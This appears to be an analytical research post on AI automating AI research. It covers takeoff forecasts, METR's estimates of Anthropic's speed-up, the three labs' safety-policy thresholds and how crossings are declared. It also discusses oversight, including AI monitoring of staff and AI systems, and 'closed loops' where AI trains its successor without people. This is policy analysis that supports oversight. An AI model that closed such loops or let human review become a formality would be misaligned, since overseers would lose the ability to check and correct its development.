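They looked for the cause of the miss in both the settings and the structure of their model, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their main candidate explanations involves coding when AI is close to the Automated Coder milestone. That would fit with a change in December 2025, when the team sharply reduced the speed-up it expected before full coding automation. About half of one part of that reduction came from correcting the programming error, and the other half from choosing a less optimistic curve between present AI and the milestone. If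 METR is right, the old curve may have been more accurate.

### Faster and slower views

Christiano also changed his view of how fast takeoff would be more than his view of its shape. In November 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano called for a pause in work on more capable algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is. Christiano's forecast is still compatible with the gradual takeoff he defended in 2018.

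In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He notes that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point after which people are increasingly out of the loop and progress should keep accelerating.

Lambert, writing in September before METR's report, expected what he calls lossy self-improvement. In his view, the research that AI can automate is too narrow, adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and AI can do little about resource shortages or company politics. He thinks AI will mainly help keep progress going as each further gain gets more expensive. Lambert also lists podcast forecasts by three AI researchers, including John Schulman, who expected AI to make researchers ten times as productive in about two years, and Charlie O'Neill,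 who expected this to take five to ten years. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers were already about ten times as productive by November, so either informed people disagree widely or they mean different things by productivity.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two skills the original treats as one. The first is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which AI can practise because the large run shows whether the prediction was right. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful model. If AI improves at both equally fast, the variant gives June 2027 for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

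### Whether the errors point to a threshold

METR's assessment already pointed to a gradual start, and even Tadepalli's much lower figures include a speed-up before full automation. If METR is right, the forecasters were wrong mainly about how fast the speed-up would grow.

The rise may also have steepened. The two speed-ups that Lifland and colleagues used for filtering, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, imply that AI's extra contribution to the pace grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, it would have been under 0.06 the previous November. Anyone who measured the speed-up once a year would have seen almost nothing in 2025 and a large effect in 2026, even though AI crossed no threshold in between.

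But nearly all the forecasters scored here assumed a smooth rise, so their errors don't rule out a later jump. The models differ most on judgement that is hard to check. AI has not yet taken over that judgement at any company, and a jump could still come when it does.

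## Thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies with thresholds for AI research automation. A company that has promised to act at a threshold has to decide whether it has reached it. AI's help with research increases gradually, so each company had to choose a point on a continuous scale, and they didn't all use the same scale.

### Where the three companies draw the line

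Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that is reached if either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also has two levels, one for faster progress and one for full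 automation.

| Company and threshold | Defined by | Where the line is | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Capability | Could replace all research scientists and engineers | Stronger security, monitoring and external review |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Pace | Twice the earlier pace | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Help to researchers | One good assistant each | Security controls |
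| OpenAI, Critical | Capability or pace | Superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Pace | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Strong protection against theft of the model |
| Google, automation level 1 | Capability | Could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection still |

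None of the companies sets a threshold at a partial share of work automated, such as half of all research tasks. Anthropic measures that share, but no level of it triggers any action. A share would be easier to observe than a change in pace, though it would depend on which tasks were counted.

The thresholds are far apart. If an AI assistant is worth as much as another researcher, OpenAI's High level corresponds to a labour uplift of 1.4 to 2, depending on how much the assistant and the researcher duplicate each other's work. With Redwood Research's weights, that uplift makes overall progress 14 to 31 per cent faster. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, requires an uplift of about 5.3, while OpenAI's Critical level, a fivefold pace, requires about 34. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's Critical level.

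OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and puts GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of its levels, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

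### Twice as fast as what

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' worth of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At a doubled pace, it would grow about 81-fold in a year.

The new pace has to be double both the pace the company would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. The second condition prevents one slow year from making ordinary progress look like a dramatic acceleration.

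The first baseline is harder to define because the policy's wording doesn't settle whether the expected pace should include the effects of recent hiring and new methods. On METR's central figures, causes other than AI would by themselves have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.2 times the old one. The company has doubled its old pace, so it is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it should now expect to without AI, which is less than a doubling.

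In July, Anthropic also decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing, even if progress would have halved without it, because the speedup from AI and the underlying slowdown might continue to cancel out. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect self-acceleration, but less so for one used to decide how well to protect a model from theft. A thief would get all of the model's help with research, whether or not the original owner's progress has sped up.

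### From low risk to a threshold met

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on later evidence, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field.

METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. This matters for where to put a threshold, because a company that asks only whether AI can replace its researchers may correctly answer no while its pace of progress doubles. Anthropic's policy already allowed the threshold to be met based on the pace of progress, so the weakness was more in the argument about risk than in the threshold.

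In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two and still rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as less confident than before because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how the dispute continued. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast. In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They disagreed less about the facts than about whether "less than a factor of 2" fairly described the 1.97 that METR had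 calculated.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the issue to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra compared the policy with METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

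On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

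The change from August to November therefore happened both because Anthropic's models had improved and because the company was now relying on the word "expect" in its policy, which lets it act before the evidence is complete. This makes sense for a safety rule, since benchmark scores reflect research that people did months earlier. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when, and it had METR leave its forecasts out of the public assessment.

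Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts only if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. If Anthropic applied that condition in its determination, it now expects progress to keep speeding up. METR's assessment did not establish that this will happen.

### How far the date can move

Suppose a company progresses at 1.2 times its old pace in January, and this multiple rises by 0.1 each month until it reaches 2 in September. The company could declare that it had crossed the threshold on very different dates, even though its progress would be the same.

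| How the company decides | When it declares a crossing |
|---|---|
| It correctly forecasts its pace six months ahead | March |
| Its index makes the pace look 0.3 higher than it is | June |
| It knows its current pace exactly | September |
| Its index makes the pace look 0.3 lower than it is | December |
| It uses a baseline that is 20 per cent higher | January of the next year |
| It waits until a full year's gains are double | March of the next year |

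All of these errors and choices are realistic. In this example, the pace takes 13 months to rise from 1.5 to 2.8, the bottom and top of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic. On Anthropic's index, the difference between factors of 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, which is far too small to measure.

Measurement may also get worse as models approach a threshold. Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. When models reach the top scores on a company's tests, the company has to rely more on staff surveys and judgement.

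A company could make its decisions less arbitrary by fixing the baseline period and the index in advance, and by publishing a range with its estimate. It could also state how likely it thinks it is that the threshold has been crossed. Readers would learn more from a probability that rises from 30 to 45 to 60 per cent over three reports than from two reports of "not yet" followed by one of "met".

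### What a crossing changes

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to stop training beyond a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses in February 2026, partly because it saw no sense in stopping while competitors went ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments.

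The company now plans ambitious research on security, more systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, it would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or AI systems. It would delay development if it had a significant lead and couldn't make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures and its own were weaker.

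A company can cross a threshold based on its pace without having a particular model to which these duties clearly apply. Anthropic requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, and it defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold. In November it said that the threshold had been met but that its newest released model had probably not met it.

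OpenAI's apparently stricter rule would halt development at the Critical level, but only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company prepared stronger safeguards for its release. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to a short pause, or to none if the safeguards were ready. Google requires an internal review before it releases a model that has reached one of its levels or uses the model for high-risk internal work, such as automating AI research, but it lets development continue.

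### Lines on pace and rules about people

The best argument for keeping a numerical threshold, even an imprecise one, is that Anthropic's has already forced the company to explain itself. Because the policy specified a doubling, METR had a number to compare with the company's private data, and Anthropic had to tell investors where it stood. If the company had promised only to watch for significant acceleration, it could have given the same reassurance in August and November.

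The threshold would work better as one of several. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. A company could start keeping fuller records at a speed-up of 1.25, bring in outside reviewers at 1.5 and strengthen security further at 2. An error of 0.2 in the measured speed-up would then make one step happen early or late, rather than determining whether the company acted at all.

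The alternative is to regulate how AI does research rather than how fast research progresses. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of the Institute for Security and Technology's work on the subject, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The clearest case is a closed loop, in which AI chooses the experiments, interprets them and trains its successor without people. An inspector could look for a closed loop in a company's logs without estimating how fast progress would have been without AI.

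Current policies contain parts of such a rule. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes possible. It also reports that the company is considering a policy change to keep people in control.

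Commercial pressure is a reason to make this binding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. A company would also be most tempted to drop human review once its agents were much faster than the people they wait for, which is also when it would have the least time to notice a mistake.

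But human involvement comes in degrees too. A person who approves a thousand experiments a day without reading them is formally in the loop. Anthropic's employees already can't read everything their agents produce. A useful rule would have to specify what people must do. For example, it could require someone outside the project to understand and approve each change to how the next model is trained.

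A rule on closed loops would also have missed the speedup that METR found at Anthropic in 2026, because people there still set the priorities. A limit on the pace of progress covers that case. The rule on closed loops covers a laboratory that removes people from the research before its scores show any faster progress.
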